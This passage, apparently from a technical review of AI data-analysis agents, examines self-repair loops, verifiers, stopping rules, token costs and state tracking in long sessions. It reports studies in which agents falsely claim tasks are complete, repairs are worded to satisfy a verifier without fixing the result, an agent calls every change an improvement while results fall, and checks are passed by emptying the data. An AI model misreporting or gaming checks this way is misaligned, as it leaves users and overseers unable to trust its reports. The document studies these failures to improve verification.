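| Expert exam, multiple choice | 11.00% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.50% |

In a SAT puzzle, the model must choose which statements are true so that a long list of conditions holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check, because the model only has to go through the conditions. None of the five models changed more than 2.1% of the SAT answers from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed many answers, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

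On the reasoning benchmark, self-criticism also helped more in the parts where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). Stronger models had less to gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, corrected 10.56% of the exam answers but changed 9.32% from right to wrong. Some models revise almost automatically. In a word game, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

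Stav and colleagues tested neither code nor data analysis, but the pattern suggests where self-criticism could help. If the question asks for three countries and the table has four, the model can find the mistake by rereading. It can't find out that way whether the amounts include refunds, because it would be using the same information as before.

### A model of repair and damage

Repeated reflection can therefore raise or lower accuracy. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, published a simple model of this in July 2026. Let *Q* be the share of results that are right. One round of repair fixes a wrong result with probability *a* and breaks a right one with probability *b*. If every result goes through repair, the right results after the round are the right ones that survived, *Q*(1 − *b*), plus the wrong ones that the repair fixed, (1 − *Q*)*a*:

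*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *Q*)*a*

The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, that is, when (1 − *Q*)*a* = *Qb*. Solving for *Q* gives the level at which the loop settles:

*Q*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Subtracting *Q*\* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast the loop gets there:

*Q*′ − *Q*\* = (1 − *a* − *b*)(*Q* − *Q*\*)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, the loop settles at 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and each round leaves 60% of the distance:

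| Start | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.696 | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.769 | 0.75 |

This repairer is three times as likely to fix a wrong result as to break a right one, yet it makes a good agent worse. If 90 of 100 results are right, one round of repair breaks 9 and fixes 3. If 60 are right, it breaks 6 and fixes 12. After enough forced repairs, accuracy settles at the same level however accurate the first attempts were.

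Measured rates for a data task exist. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, gave five systems the same 1,785 database queries and let each revise them once. Of these queries, 1,130 were right and 655 were wrong, but the systems were not told which. All of them used GPT-5 as their general-purpose model, and two added small specialised models. The table turns the counts into *a*, *b* and the level at which repeated passes would settle if the rates stayed the same:

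| System | Wrong queries fixed (*a*) | Right queries broken (*b*) | Right after one pass (63.3% before) | Would settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 261 (39.8%) | 18 (1.6%) | 76.9% | 96% |
| MAGIC | 247 (37.7%) | 80 (7.1%) | 72.7% | 84% |
| SHARE | 228 (34.8%) | 117 (10.4%) | 69.5% | 77% |
| SQLFixAgent | 114 (17.4%) | 62 (5.5%) | 66.2% | 76% |
| TK-Boost (adapted) | 239 (36.5%) | 178 (15.8%) | 66.7% | 70% |

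Four of the systems fixed similar numbers of queries and differed mainly in how many they broke. TK-Boost looks worst, but it is designed to work inside a query-writing agent, so this test may understate its performance.

The model predicts some of the detailed results correctly but not others. On one set of queries that started at 80.1%, above TK-Boost's level of 70%, TK-Boost lowered the score to 76.8%, as the equation predicts. The equation predicts that SHARE would lower it too, but SHARE raised it to 83.0%. On a set of scientific queries that started at 55.4%, the equation predicts that SHARE would raise the score, but it fell to 49.1%. The rates *a* and *b* evidently differ from one kind of data to another, so a developer can't measure them once and rely on them everywhere.

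### The assumptions and the 60.6-point result

The equation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, that a result is either right or wrong, and that the chance of a successful repair depends on nothing else. The assumption of constant rates is the least realistic, because the easy mistakes are fixed early and the hard ones remain. In Arimbur's tests on MBPP, Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 64% of the remaining failures in the first repair round, 38% in the second, 20% in the third and 6% in the fourth. Wu and colleagues measured a similar decline with Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth.

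The level at which the loop settles falls as *a* falls, unless *b* shrinks at the same rate, so a loop can improve results for two rounds and then make them worse. The model treats all wrong results alike, though a misspelled column and a misunderstood question are not equally easy to repair. It also can't represent partly right answers, such as a report with four correct figures out of five.

The paper's best-known result needs careful interpretation because it comes from a stress test. Its stopping method, VRR-Stop, beat a fixed five rounds of repair by 60.6 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers changed numbers or conditions only in the copy of the problem that went to the repairer, so the repairer solved the wrong problem. Five forced repairs cut the share of right answers from 70.0% to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop ended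 at 72.2%.

The gain over making no repairs was 2.2 points, and its confidence interval included zero. When the repairer received the correct problem, five forced repairs raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%, and the chance of breaking a right answer in the first round was 0.02. The stress test shows how much harm a misinformed repairer can do, but not how often this happens in normal use. A data analysis agent could face a similar problem if its harness shortened the history and dropped a definition, but Wu and colleagues did not test that case.

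### How acceptance can rise while accuracy falls

A developer usually can't observe *Q*, because nobody knows the right answers. What the developer can observe is how often a verifier accepts the results. Let *m* be the chance that the verifier misses an error and accepts a wrong result, and *r* the chance that it rejects a right one. The share of accepted results is

*A* = (1 − *Q*)*m* + *Q*(1 − *r*)

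Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong results (*m* = 0.3) and rejects 20% of right ones (*r* = 0.2). When 90% of the results are right, it accepts 75% of them all. After the round of repair that cuts the share of right results, *Q*, to 84%, it accepts 72%. If *m* and *r* stay fixed and the verifier accepts right results more often than wrong ones, its acceptance rate falls when accuracy falls.

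Acceptance can rise while accuracy falls only if the verifier's error rates change. This can happen because the repairer rewrites the result to answer the verifier's objections. Suppose that after the repair the verifier misses 60% of errors and rejects only 10% of correct results. It then accepts 0.16 × 0.6 + 0.84 × 0.9 = 85% of results, up from 75%, although accuracy has fallen six points to 84%. In a data analysis, the verifier might object that the agent has not dealt with missing values, and the agent might add the sentence "the data contain no missing values", which removes the objection without changing the reported number.

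In one such case from Wu and colleagues' stress test, the first answer, 75 dollars, was right, but the verifier accepted it in only four of eight votes. The repairer, working from the altered problem, changed the answer to 40 dollars, which the verifier accepted in six votes. A repair changed a right answer to a wrong one at some point in 55% of the 500 problems, and the verifier accepted 24% of these damaging repairs by majority vote.

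The verifiers in these experiments were often the same small models that wrote the answers. Mistral-7B accepted 71% of wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 73%, while Llama-3-8B rejected 61% of right ones. Larger models are probably more accurate verifiers, but a rising acceptance rate is still weak evidence of progress unless someone measures *m* and *r* again on the later results.

### A right answer discarded

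A repair can also do harm in an ordinary data task. For example, an agent discarded its correct answer to DAB's question about sales agents because of a warning about damaged identifiers. The warning was in notes that Ma and colleagues gave agents for all 13 questions about that dataset, though the damage didn't matter for this one. Without the notes, the agent had no reason for suspicion and was right in two of five attempts.

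The warning was true of the dataset, but the agent mistakenly treated it as evidence against a particular result. It could have counted how many of the identifiers it used had no match, and kept its answer if there were none. Ignoring such warnings would be no better, because agents that had no note about the damaged spending data never found the damage. An agent needs to test whether a warning applies before it changes anything.

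### When independent checks help

The repair-and-damage model also shows what a verifier can contribute. Suppose the loop repairs only the results that the verifier rejects. A wrong result then gets repaired only if the verifier catches it, and a right result is at risk only if the verifier rejects it by mistake:

*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − *rb*) + (1 − *Q*)(1 − *m*)*a*

The loop now settles at (1 − *m*)*a* / ((1 − *m*)*a* + *rb*). With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 as before, a verifier that misses 40% of errors and rejects 20% of right results raises the level from 0.75 to 0.18/0.20 = 0.90. A verifier that accepts right and wrong results equally often leaves the level at 0.75, but the loop takes longer to reach it.

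The formula is optimistic because it treats the verifier's chances of catching an error in each round as independent. In practice, a verifier that misses a silent error once will often miss it again.

MIRA keeps a store of past corrections to queries on the same database. Before reusing one, it checks against the data whether the current query contains the same error. The researchers compared this version on 371 queries with one that replaced the check with a language model that chose corrections by similarity. With the check, MIRA fixed 42 queries and broke 3. Without it, MIRA fixed 40 and broke 14, so the check mainly protected queries that were already right. An agent working on a new dataset has no store of confirmed corrections, but it can still look at the data before changing a query.

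Yan and colleagues' system, RADAR, protects correct results differently, by discarding any repair of a crashed query that reads from different data sources than the original. It also checks against the data to catch errors. When the researchers switched off the checks, feedback and repairs together, silent errors across 1,054 tasks rose from 289 to 377, and RADAR's overall score on DABstep fell from 52.4% to 42.2%.

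The advantage held with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On KramaBench, RADAR scored 0.738. DA-Agent, which has no separate verifier, scored 0.610, and DS-STAR, whose verifier is a language model that reads the plan, code and output, scored 0.530. The systems differ in many other ways, but the comparison gives little reason to think that a verifier that only reads will make up for missing checks on the data.

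A check can work without a language model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three files of hourly measurements of the Earth's magnetic activity. The files had no header row, so pandas took the first row of data as column names, and the join that followed produced 260 times too many rows without raising an error. A simple rule that flags any step that multiplies the rows more than fivefold caught the problem on a sample of 100 rows. Other parts of the system then found the cause, and the next attempt passed. This is a single case, but the rule takes very little computation.

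Tests like this one turn a silent error into one the agent can debug. In *VDSAgents* (2025), a set of tests checks a dataset for missing values, duplicates and lost data after the agent has cleaned it. Each test returns its name, whether the data passed and a message. A failure starts the same repair procedure as a crash. If three repairs don't solve the problem, the system asks a person or goes back to the original plan.

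A second model can be a useful judge of an agent's work if it can examine the right evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared Sauron, a verifier that can search the full record of a run, with Gandalf, which can't. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, Gandalf did well at judging whether agents had followed the required steps, with an F1 score of 0.90, but Sauron scored 0.97. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

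The gap between Sauron and its two competitors became much wider when the researchers inserted faults in which an agent's action silently changed nothing. Sauron scored 1.00 on a measure of how well a verifier separates faulty runs from clean ones, while the competitors scored −0.10 and −0.20. A judge without access to the run must rely on the agent's account of what it did.

A model can misjudge changes even when it has the full record. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a sign-up page to attract more users, and measured its success with simulated visitors. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell. A stronger model then judged the changes. It read the page, the edits and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject any change the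 evidence didn't support. Still, 44% of the changes it accepted had lowered sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

On another task, where the judge could verify success from the files themselves, it made no such false acceptances. Park and Choi's study was a small pilot and did not involve data analysis, but the difference between the two tasks is relevant here. A judge that reads a trajectory can notice that a report claims to exclude trial accounts when the query includes them, but it can't find a code for missing values in a column that the agent never inspected.

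Recomputing the answer has the same limitation, because both agents may make the same assumption. In the order-value example, a second agent could calculate the mean again in SQL without seeing the first agent's code. It would also get 94.95, because both calculations include the 50 rows with the amount −1.

A figure from another source gives a better check, if the agent compares the right quantity. Suppose the accounts department's records show 950 orders worth 95,000 in total, while the file has 1,000 rows with amounts that add up to 94,950. The totals differ by only 0.05%, which most people would put down to rounding. Comparing the number of orders with the number of rows reveals the error.

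## Deciding when to stop

The agent can expose the error in the order-value example by comparing its answer with the accounts department's records, but only if it does so before the run ends. That run ended after two scripts because the model returned an answer and the harness accepted it. The harness's only other way to end the run was the step limit.

### Who ends the loop

| What ends the run | How the harness recognises it | Example |
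|---|---|---|
| The model | A reply without a tool call, a call to a "final answer" tool, or an agreed phrase | Smolagents provides a tool called final_answer |
| A verifier | A verdict that the work is good enough | DS-STAR's verifier returns "sufficient" |
| A limit | A counter, a clock or a bill | In AgenticDataBench, Smolagents could take 40 steps and DA-Agent 80 |
| A stagnation detector | Repeated actions, or several rounds without improvement | The coding agent OpenHands can mark a run as "stuck" |
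| A person | An interruption, or a question that only the user can answer | A user explains whether "revenue" includes refunds |

Most harnesses combine several of these, but stopping usually depends mainly on the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) compares the stopping rules of 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13, the loop normally ends on a signal from the model. In three, the framework's code decides, and the documentation for the last one gives no rule. The researchers chose the frameworks for variety, so the counts do not show how common each rule is in general.

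The most common signal to stop is a reply that contains no tool call. This rule is easy to program, but it treats every plain-text reply as a decision to stop. If the model writes "Next I will remove the refunds" but doesn't include the code, the run ends. OpenHands marks such a run as "finished", a status it defines as having completed the task. A log of finished runs can therefore include some in which the agent stopped calling tools before the task was done.

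Better labels would help. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, proposes five end states and insists that an error or an exhausted budget must never count as success. The examples from data analysis are new here:

| End state | In a data analysis |
|---|---|
| Success | The answer passed its checks |
| No-op | A monthly report is due, but no new data have arrived |
| Blocked | The agent needs a password, a file or a definition it can't find |
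| Stalled | Rounds continue, but nothing improves |
| Exhausted | The budget ran out first |

Macedo read 50 published loop designs for coding agents, without running them, and found that 74% named their end states.

When DS-STAR runs out of rounds, it returns an answer that looks the same as one its verifier accepted. Returning an answer is sensible, because an unfinished plan can still be right, but the user should know that the rounds ran out.

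### Stopping too early and running on

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of general agents into ten types, three of which concern stopping. The agent may stop before the task is complete (premature termination), continue after it is complete (termination miss), or repeat earlier steps for no good reason (step loop).

On the NexPay question from DABstep, an agent that stops too early might average the payments by country and return the whole list when the question asked for only the top three. It might also find no rows for NexPay because of a misspelled filter and report that the merchant had no such payments. The second answer is worse because the user has no obvious reason to doubt it.

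An agent that doesn't recognize that it has finished might find the right three countries, then calculate them again with another library, draw a chart nobody asked for and look for outliers. If it then drops some large payments, the right answer becomes wrong. An agent in a step loop might keep rerunning the same failing date conversion with trivial changes.

Agents can also keep running without repeating themselves. Each round may produce a new table or chart that brings them no closer to the answer. This kind of stagnation is the hardest to detect because the trajectory looks like steady work.

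Stopping too early is harder to notice than running too long, which increases the bill and the waiting time. An early stop saves money and usually looks like success, so a developer who monitors only cost and finish rates will miss it.

### What running on costs

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of code and output, and the harness sends the whole history on every call. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the *n*th 2,000*n*. After *n* steps the model has read

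2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)

tokens. That is 420,000 for 20 steps and 1,640,000 for 40, so twice as many steps cost almost four times as much. The last 20 steps alone read 1,220,000 tokens. At $1.25 per million input tokens, the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro in *DS-STAR*, the input costs about $0.53 for the shorter run and $2.05 for the longer one. An agent that runs on is therefore wasting its most expensive steps.

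Caching changes the price but not the amount of text. Many providers charge less for input that starts with the same text as a recent call, because they can reuse the work they did on it. In an agent's loop, each call repeats everything before it and adds a little at the end, so most of the input qualifies. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, an assumption for illustration, the sums look like this:

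| Steps | New text | Repeated text | Total tokens read | Equivalent at full price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 380,000 | 420,000 | 78,000 |
| 40 | 80,000 | 1,560,000 | 1,640,000 | 236,000 |

The longer run now costs three times as much as the shorter one instead of four times as much. The repeated text still takes up room in the context window.

The discount applies only while the beginning of the text stays the same, so shortening the history can make a run more expensive. A harness that sends only the latest 15 steps, dropping the oldest one on each call, sends about 990,000 tokens over 40 steps, compared with 1,640,000 if it sent everything. But from step 16 the text begins differently on every call, so the provider charges almost all of it at full price. The run costs the equivalent of about 800,000 full-price tokens, more than three times as much as sending everything. Shortening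 the history rarely and in large pieces keeps more of the discount.

Token counts are a poor guide to cost. In AgenticDataBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 408,300 tokens per task in Claude Code and 123,700 in DA-Agent, yet Claude Code was slightly cheaper, at $0.47 against $0.52. Sun and colleagues point to Claude Code's better use of the cache. DA-Agent also tends to write large blocks of code, which may have contributed because output tokens cost more than input tokens.

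Some designs avoid resending the history. DS-STAR's calls include only the latest script and output, so a late round uses only somewhat more tokens than an early one. But DS-STAR makes two model calls at the start and four in each round, so a run that uses all 20 rounds makes at least 82 calls.

### Do more rounds help?

In DS-STAR's experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the hard DABstep questions took 5.6 rounds on average before the verifier accepted the plan, and the easy ones took 3.0. More than half of the easy questions needed only one round, so the rest must have averaged at least five. Of the hard questions, 98% needed at least one more round after the first plan.

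The developers then lowered the limit from 20 rounds to 15, 10 and 5. Accuracy increased with the limit, and on the hard questions it rose at every step, reaching 45.24% at 20 rounds. The developers did not test limits above 20. The result also does not show that all the extra rounds were useful, because raising the limit does not change a run that the verifier has already accepted.

AgenticDataBench seems to show the opposite. Sun and colleagues sampled up to ten tasks that had failed because the agent ran out of steps or total time, and reran them with higher limits. Scores did not improve significantly, and the agents mostly used the extra steps and time to continue the same unproductive loop. They did the same for tasks in which a single step had timed out. Longer timeouts did not raise scores significantly either, and sometimes led the agent to a less effective approach. This may be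 because a timeout forces the agent to look for a faster method.

The two experiments gave extra rounds to very different runs. DS-STAR's lowest limit of 5 rounds is below the average of 5.6 for a hard question, so it must have cut off many runs that were going normally. In AgenticDataBench, Smolagents averaged 18 to 24 steps with a limit of 40, and DA-Agent averaged 14 to 20 with a limit of 80, so a run that reached either limit was probably already going wrong.

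The loops also used extra rounds differently. DS-STAR's verifier could reject a result and its router could delete a faulty step, so the next round might start without the mistake. The harnesses in AgenticDataBench had no separate judge or built-in way to go back, so a stuck agent took its extra steps with the mistake still in its history.

The AgenticDataBench rerun is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Fewer than 0.6% of tasks exceeded the overall limits, which would be at most about 25 of the 4,128 runs if the figure covers all twelve combinations of model and harness. Because so few tasks exceeded the limits, raising them could hardly have changed the benchmark's results.

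Most unfinished runs did not hit an overall limit. On average, 97.9% of runs finished and about 2.1% did not, which is several times the share that hit an overall limit. The share of finished runs ranged from 88.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Codex to 100% for two of the Smolagents combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Codex alone left about 41 of its 344 tasks unfinished, and its usual problem was stopping early.

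A sensible limit is somewhat longer than almost all successful runs on similar questions. A shorter limit cuts off good work, and a much longer one mainly lets stuck agents keep running. Even within the limit, more work does not always help. Forced repairs can damage right answers, and in LongDS more steps did not mean higher accuracy.

### Do models know how far they have got?

If a harness lets the model end the run, the model has to recognise when the task is complete. Wang and colleagues tested whether models can do this on τ²-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers with problems such as a broken phone connection. They told each model to end every message to the customer with a label for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program determined the true stage from the state of the simulated system.

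Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of phone tasks almost always left out the label. Among the models that supplied it, accuracy depended heavily on the stage:

| Model | Before any change | Partly done | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
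| Claude Opus 5 | – | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The older models often mislabelled their stage in the middle of the task. Most of these wrong labels named a stage they had already passed, while 10% to 18% marked the task as complete too soon. The newer models labelled the middle more reliably but often missed the end. After completion, all the wrong labels from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 named an earlier stage. A harness that relied on such labels would tend to let the agent keep running after the task was complete.

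The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting problem. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a structured data format, so the original scoring program could not read its labels and gave it 0% at every stage. A real harness with an equally strict rule would never have received a valid label from it.

These percentages may not carry over to data analysis because they come from customer service tasks. The newer models seem to have waited for the customer to confirm that the problem was gone. On tasks that the agent could finish without handing the customer to a colleague, GPT-6 Astra did not report completion in any of the 42 messages it sent before the customer confirmed. That is reasonable in customer service, but a data analysis agent usually has nobody to confirm anything, so the same model might stop sooner or keep checking. Results also differed greatly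 between tests. In a second experiment, with scripted scheduling and support tasks, Claude Opus 5 labelled 98.8% of completed tasks correctly.

Three other results seem more likely to carry over, because they do not depend on a customer. τ²-bench has a mode in which the agent works alone and ends the run by calling a "done" tool, much like a data analysis agent. Runs that ended this way scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks with GPT-4.1 and on 30 with GPT-5.5. A zero does not prove that the agent stopped too early, since it could have made an earlier mistake. But in one run, the model called "done" after the connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200. An agent that reports the wrong number of countries makes a similar mistake, because the evidence is already in its context.

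In a follow-up test, researchers repeated the same question to six models that had wrongly reported an unfinished task as completed, and the models claimed completion again in all 820 responses. Asking "Are you sure you have finished?" is therefore a weak safeguard unless the prompt adds new evidence.

Models also claimed completion more often when they could not continue. In the scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the remaining step and added a note that another system would handle that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, though some models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do. A data analysis agent whose sandbox lacks a statistics library might similarly call a partial answer complete, but the study did not test this.

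They also compared stopping rules directly, with eight models and 576 runs per rule on short scheduling and support tasks:

| Rule | Tasks completed | Runs that stalled waiting for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Every message needs a stage label, and a missing label ends the run | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| A reply without a tool call goes to the user | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| The harness checks the state of the task and tells the model to continue | 40.8% | 59.0% |
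| The same, with permission to use default values for missing information | 81.1% | 18.6% |

Under the first rule, another 22.7% of runs ended because a label was missing, and only 1.6% because the model claimed completion too soon. The best result came from a harness that determined when the task was complete, but without the sentence about defaults, it did no better than the label rule. The permission to proceed mattered at least as much as the method for deciding when to stop.

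Telling an agent to use defaults would be risky in data analysis, because it would no longer stop to ask whether revenue includes refunds, and a wrong guess could go unnoticed. The harness can also check less. It can confirm that an output file exists or that a list has three entries, but no system record shows whether an average is right.

### Detecting stagnation

A basic stagnation detector looks for repetition. After each step, the harness might do this:

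```python
signature = (normalise(code), error_type or hash(output))
seen[signature] += 1
if seen[signature] == 3:
    end_run("stalled")
```

Here `normalise` removes comments and extra spaces, so cosmetic changes do not make old code look new. The rule takes little compute and needs no language model. It would catch some of the command errors that Qwen3.5 kept repeating in Codex, but only where the command did not change.

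A stopping rule based on exact repetition would have ignored most of Kimi-K2.5's failures in Codex, because the model was trying different approaches. Counting failed steps instead would penalize useful experiments like these.

An agent can also stop making progress without repeating its code. For example, it might calculate the mean order value in pandas, then in SQL and then by hand, and get 94.95 each time. A detector that compares answers instead of code would catch this. It could not distinguish a stuck agent from one that had confirmed its result, but a fourth calculation would add little in either case.

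Language models cannot yet reliably find such problems in a trajectory. When Bi and colleagues asked models to diagnose failed runs, the best, GPT-5.1, was right in only 18.15% of cases. Their own system breaks the trajectory into a graph of steps and checks for each type of failure separately. Its accuracy ranged from 28% to 54% on runs into which they had inserted failures. The system is accurate enough to help debug finished runs, but not to decide when to end a live one.

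In Park and Choi's July 2026 pilot, the agent stagnated without repeating itself, making a new change to the sign-up page in every round. When the loop accepted the agent's always favorable verdict on its own work, it kept building on changes that had made the page worse. The page ended up 19% below the best version the loop had reached.

Another version of the loop kept a change only if the number of simulated sign-ups rose. It produced better pages than the loop that relied on the agent's judgment. Pages averaged 110 sign-ups when the agent was told only "accepted" or "rejected", and 113 when it was given the full figures. In this small experiment, measurement helped mainly by keeping bad changes off the page.

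Park and Choi began the study after watching one agent work on a real product for six weeks. Its checks rewarded new analysis, and the agent passed every round they evaluated while the product's results stayed flat. They then changed the checks to count the days without any change in results. Past a certain number of days, another round of analysis no longer counted as progress. This rule detects stagnation by measuring progress toward the goal instead of activity, but the evidence is a single case without a comparison group.

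A data analysis agent can use the same approach when the task has a score. An agent building a predictive model can keep the best version so far and stop after, say, three rounds without a better score on data it has set aside. A question about last year's fraud has no score, so the nearest substitute is a list of what the question requires, such as the merchant, the period and the number of countries, plus the checks still to run. If the agent crosses nothing off the list for several rounds, it should ask the user or stop.

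### Limits and checks that fail

Even a simple limit can fail if nothing enforces it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a loop with a worker that makes attempts, a separate check that the worker can't alter, and a budget stated before the run. They found six cases in their own software and paper where a limit was written down but not enforced.

Limits on attempts can also cancel each other out. Suppose an analysis has a cleaning task and a joining task, each with three attempts, and a failed join can reopen the cleaning. Reopening a task gives it a new set of attempts. If each task also has its own allowance for reopening others, and reopening restores that too, the two can send work back and forth forever. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with one allowance *R* for the whole run. If task *i* may take *m*ᵢ attempts, the most that can happen is

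(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + … + *m*ₙ)

attempts. Five tasks with three attempts each and two repairs make at most 45, and the user can know this before the run starts.

They also enforce the budget during an attempt, because a harness that checks only between attempts can exceed the limit during a long one. They reserve part of the budget so that an agent cut off by the limit can still write down what it did. For a data analysis, that note could list the results that passed their checks and the steps that remain.

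A check that ends the loop needs testing as well. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their published collection of loops that a worker could pass by removing the thing under inspection. The equivalent in pandas is easy to write by accident:

```python
assert (sales["amount"] > 0).all()
```

If a failed join has left the table empty, this check passes because no row breaks the rule, and the loop ends in apparent success with a total of 0. Adding `assert len(sales) > 0` catches this error, but the checks may still miss others. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately ruined results. When they then damaged results in a new way, the same checks accepted 23.3% of them.

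## Keeping track of earlier results in long sessions

The answer to an analyst's first question usually leads to another question that reuses the same filters and tables, and an afternoon's work can include thirty linked requests. For each request, the agent has to know which filters, definitions, assumptions and intermediate results currently apply. These make up the analytical state.

### Three records of one session

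A session's state is stored in the conversation history, the variables in the persistent kernel, and the files on disk, which contain the source data and anything the agent has saved.

Nothing automatically keeps the three consistent. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives an example in which an agent working on an online shop reads a settings file that sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. The threshold then changes to 50 without the agent seeing it. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no because its history still contains the old value.

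The same mismatch can occur between any two of the data files, the kernel and the history. If a colleague corrects a data file after the agent has loaded it, the kernel keeps the uncorrected table. If the agent overwrites a variable, the history still shows totals from the old version. If the kernel restarts, the history describes tables that no longer exist.

### Inherit, update, try, roll back, combine

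In LongDS, Xu and colleagues sort requests by what they do to the analytical state. An invented session on the file of orders shows each kind:

| Turn | Request | Operation | Orders that should count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "An amount of −1 means missing. What is the mean order value?" | Set up a definition | All with a real amount |
| 2 | "Which month had the highest total?" | Inherit | The same |
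| 3 | "From now on, use only 2023." | Update | Real amounts from 2023 |
| 4 | "What would the mean be without orders above 500?" | Temporary change | Real amounts from 2023, up to 500 |
| 5 | "How many orders came in during March?" | Inherit | Real amounts from 2023 |
| 6 | "Under the first definition, how many orders are there?" | Roll back | All with a real amount |
| 7 | "Repeat that without orders above 500." | Combine | Real amounts from any year, up to 500 |

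Turn 4 is a trap. Suppose the agent writes this:

```python
# Turn 4
orders = orders[orders["amount"] <= 500]
print(orders["amount"].mean())

# Turn 5
print((orders["date"].dt.month == 3).sum())
```

The answer to turn 4 is right. The answer to turn 5 is too low because the filter still applies, so the count leaves out every large order in March. The history contains the words "what would the mean be", but the variable isn't labeled as temporary. Turn 6 is also harder, because the rows it needs are gone from the kernel and the agent has to reload the file. Giving the temporary table its own name, such as `up_to_500`, avoids both problems.

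An agent can also apply an update too narrowly. *StateGuard* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial model in which the user revised the cost of goods sold. The agent kept using results it had calculated from the old cost, so the final rate of return was wrong. To apply an update fully, the agent has to recalculate everything that depends on the old value.

### How errors accumulate

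Suppose each turn builds on the one before, a wrong input always produces a wrong answer, and the agent gets a turn right 95% of the time when its inputs are right. Turn *n* is then right with probability 0.95ⁿ:

| Turn | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 18% |

Over the first ten turns, the agent makes an average of 0.5 mistakes of its own but gives 2.4 wrong answers. Roughly four in five wrong answers are therefore inherited errors, meaning correct work on wrong inputs. Someone who checked the code for those turns against the requests would find no fault in it. The original mistake is usually a silent error.

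Real sessions are more forgiving, because many turns don't depend on the one before and a wrong table may be right in the rows that matter. Liao and colleagues measured how much errors spread by comparing two kinds of turn:

share wrong when at least one direct input was wrong − share wrong when every direct input was right

In the ten-turn chain this difference would be 95 points. On LongDS it was 55 points for GPT-5.5 and 63 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Inherited errors do not explain all of the LongDS difference, because a difficult session produces wrong answers both early and late, even if the early ones did not cause the late ones.

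### LongDS

Xu and colleagues published LongDS in May 2026. They took 256 notebooks from Kaggle, four from each of 64 competitions and public datasets, ran them and kept the 77 that worked and contained enough analysis. They turned three into sessions by hand, then had Codex convert the others in the same way, with reference code and a reference answer for each turn. Reviewers checked that later turns depended on earlier ones. Codex then attempted every session, and the researchers looked at where its answers differed from the reference answers to find unclear wording and faulty references. This left 68 sessions.

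Finally, they deleted reminders of earlier filters and definitions wherever the question still had only one answer without them. In a 36-turn session on Netflix's catalogue, for example, the question in turn 24 is about the top markets from turn 23 but uses the scores from turn 12, before a penalty changed them.

The notebooks are public, so models may have seen them in training. Without the data files, however, GPT-5.4 scored only 1.72%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers, and people who checked 450 of its verdicts agreed with 93% of them. All five models worked in a ReAct loop with a persistent kernel:

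| Model | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Steps per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.45% | 41.8–55.0% | 118 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50% | 36.1–50.9% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.56% | 34.8–48.4% | 170 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 39.72% | 33.1–46.3% | 115 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97% | 25.7–38.4% | 133 |

The intervals of the top four overlap, so their order is uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third and took the most steps, about five per turn, while GPT-5.4 came second with about two.

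Accuracy fell by almost 47 points from the first tenth of a session to the last. Inherited errors probably explain much of this, but later questions may also be harder, because notebooks often begin with simple counts and end with composite scores. Comparing accuracy by position can't separate these two causes. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per turn late in a session than early. They relied on variables they had already built, which gave them fewer chances to notice an old mistake.

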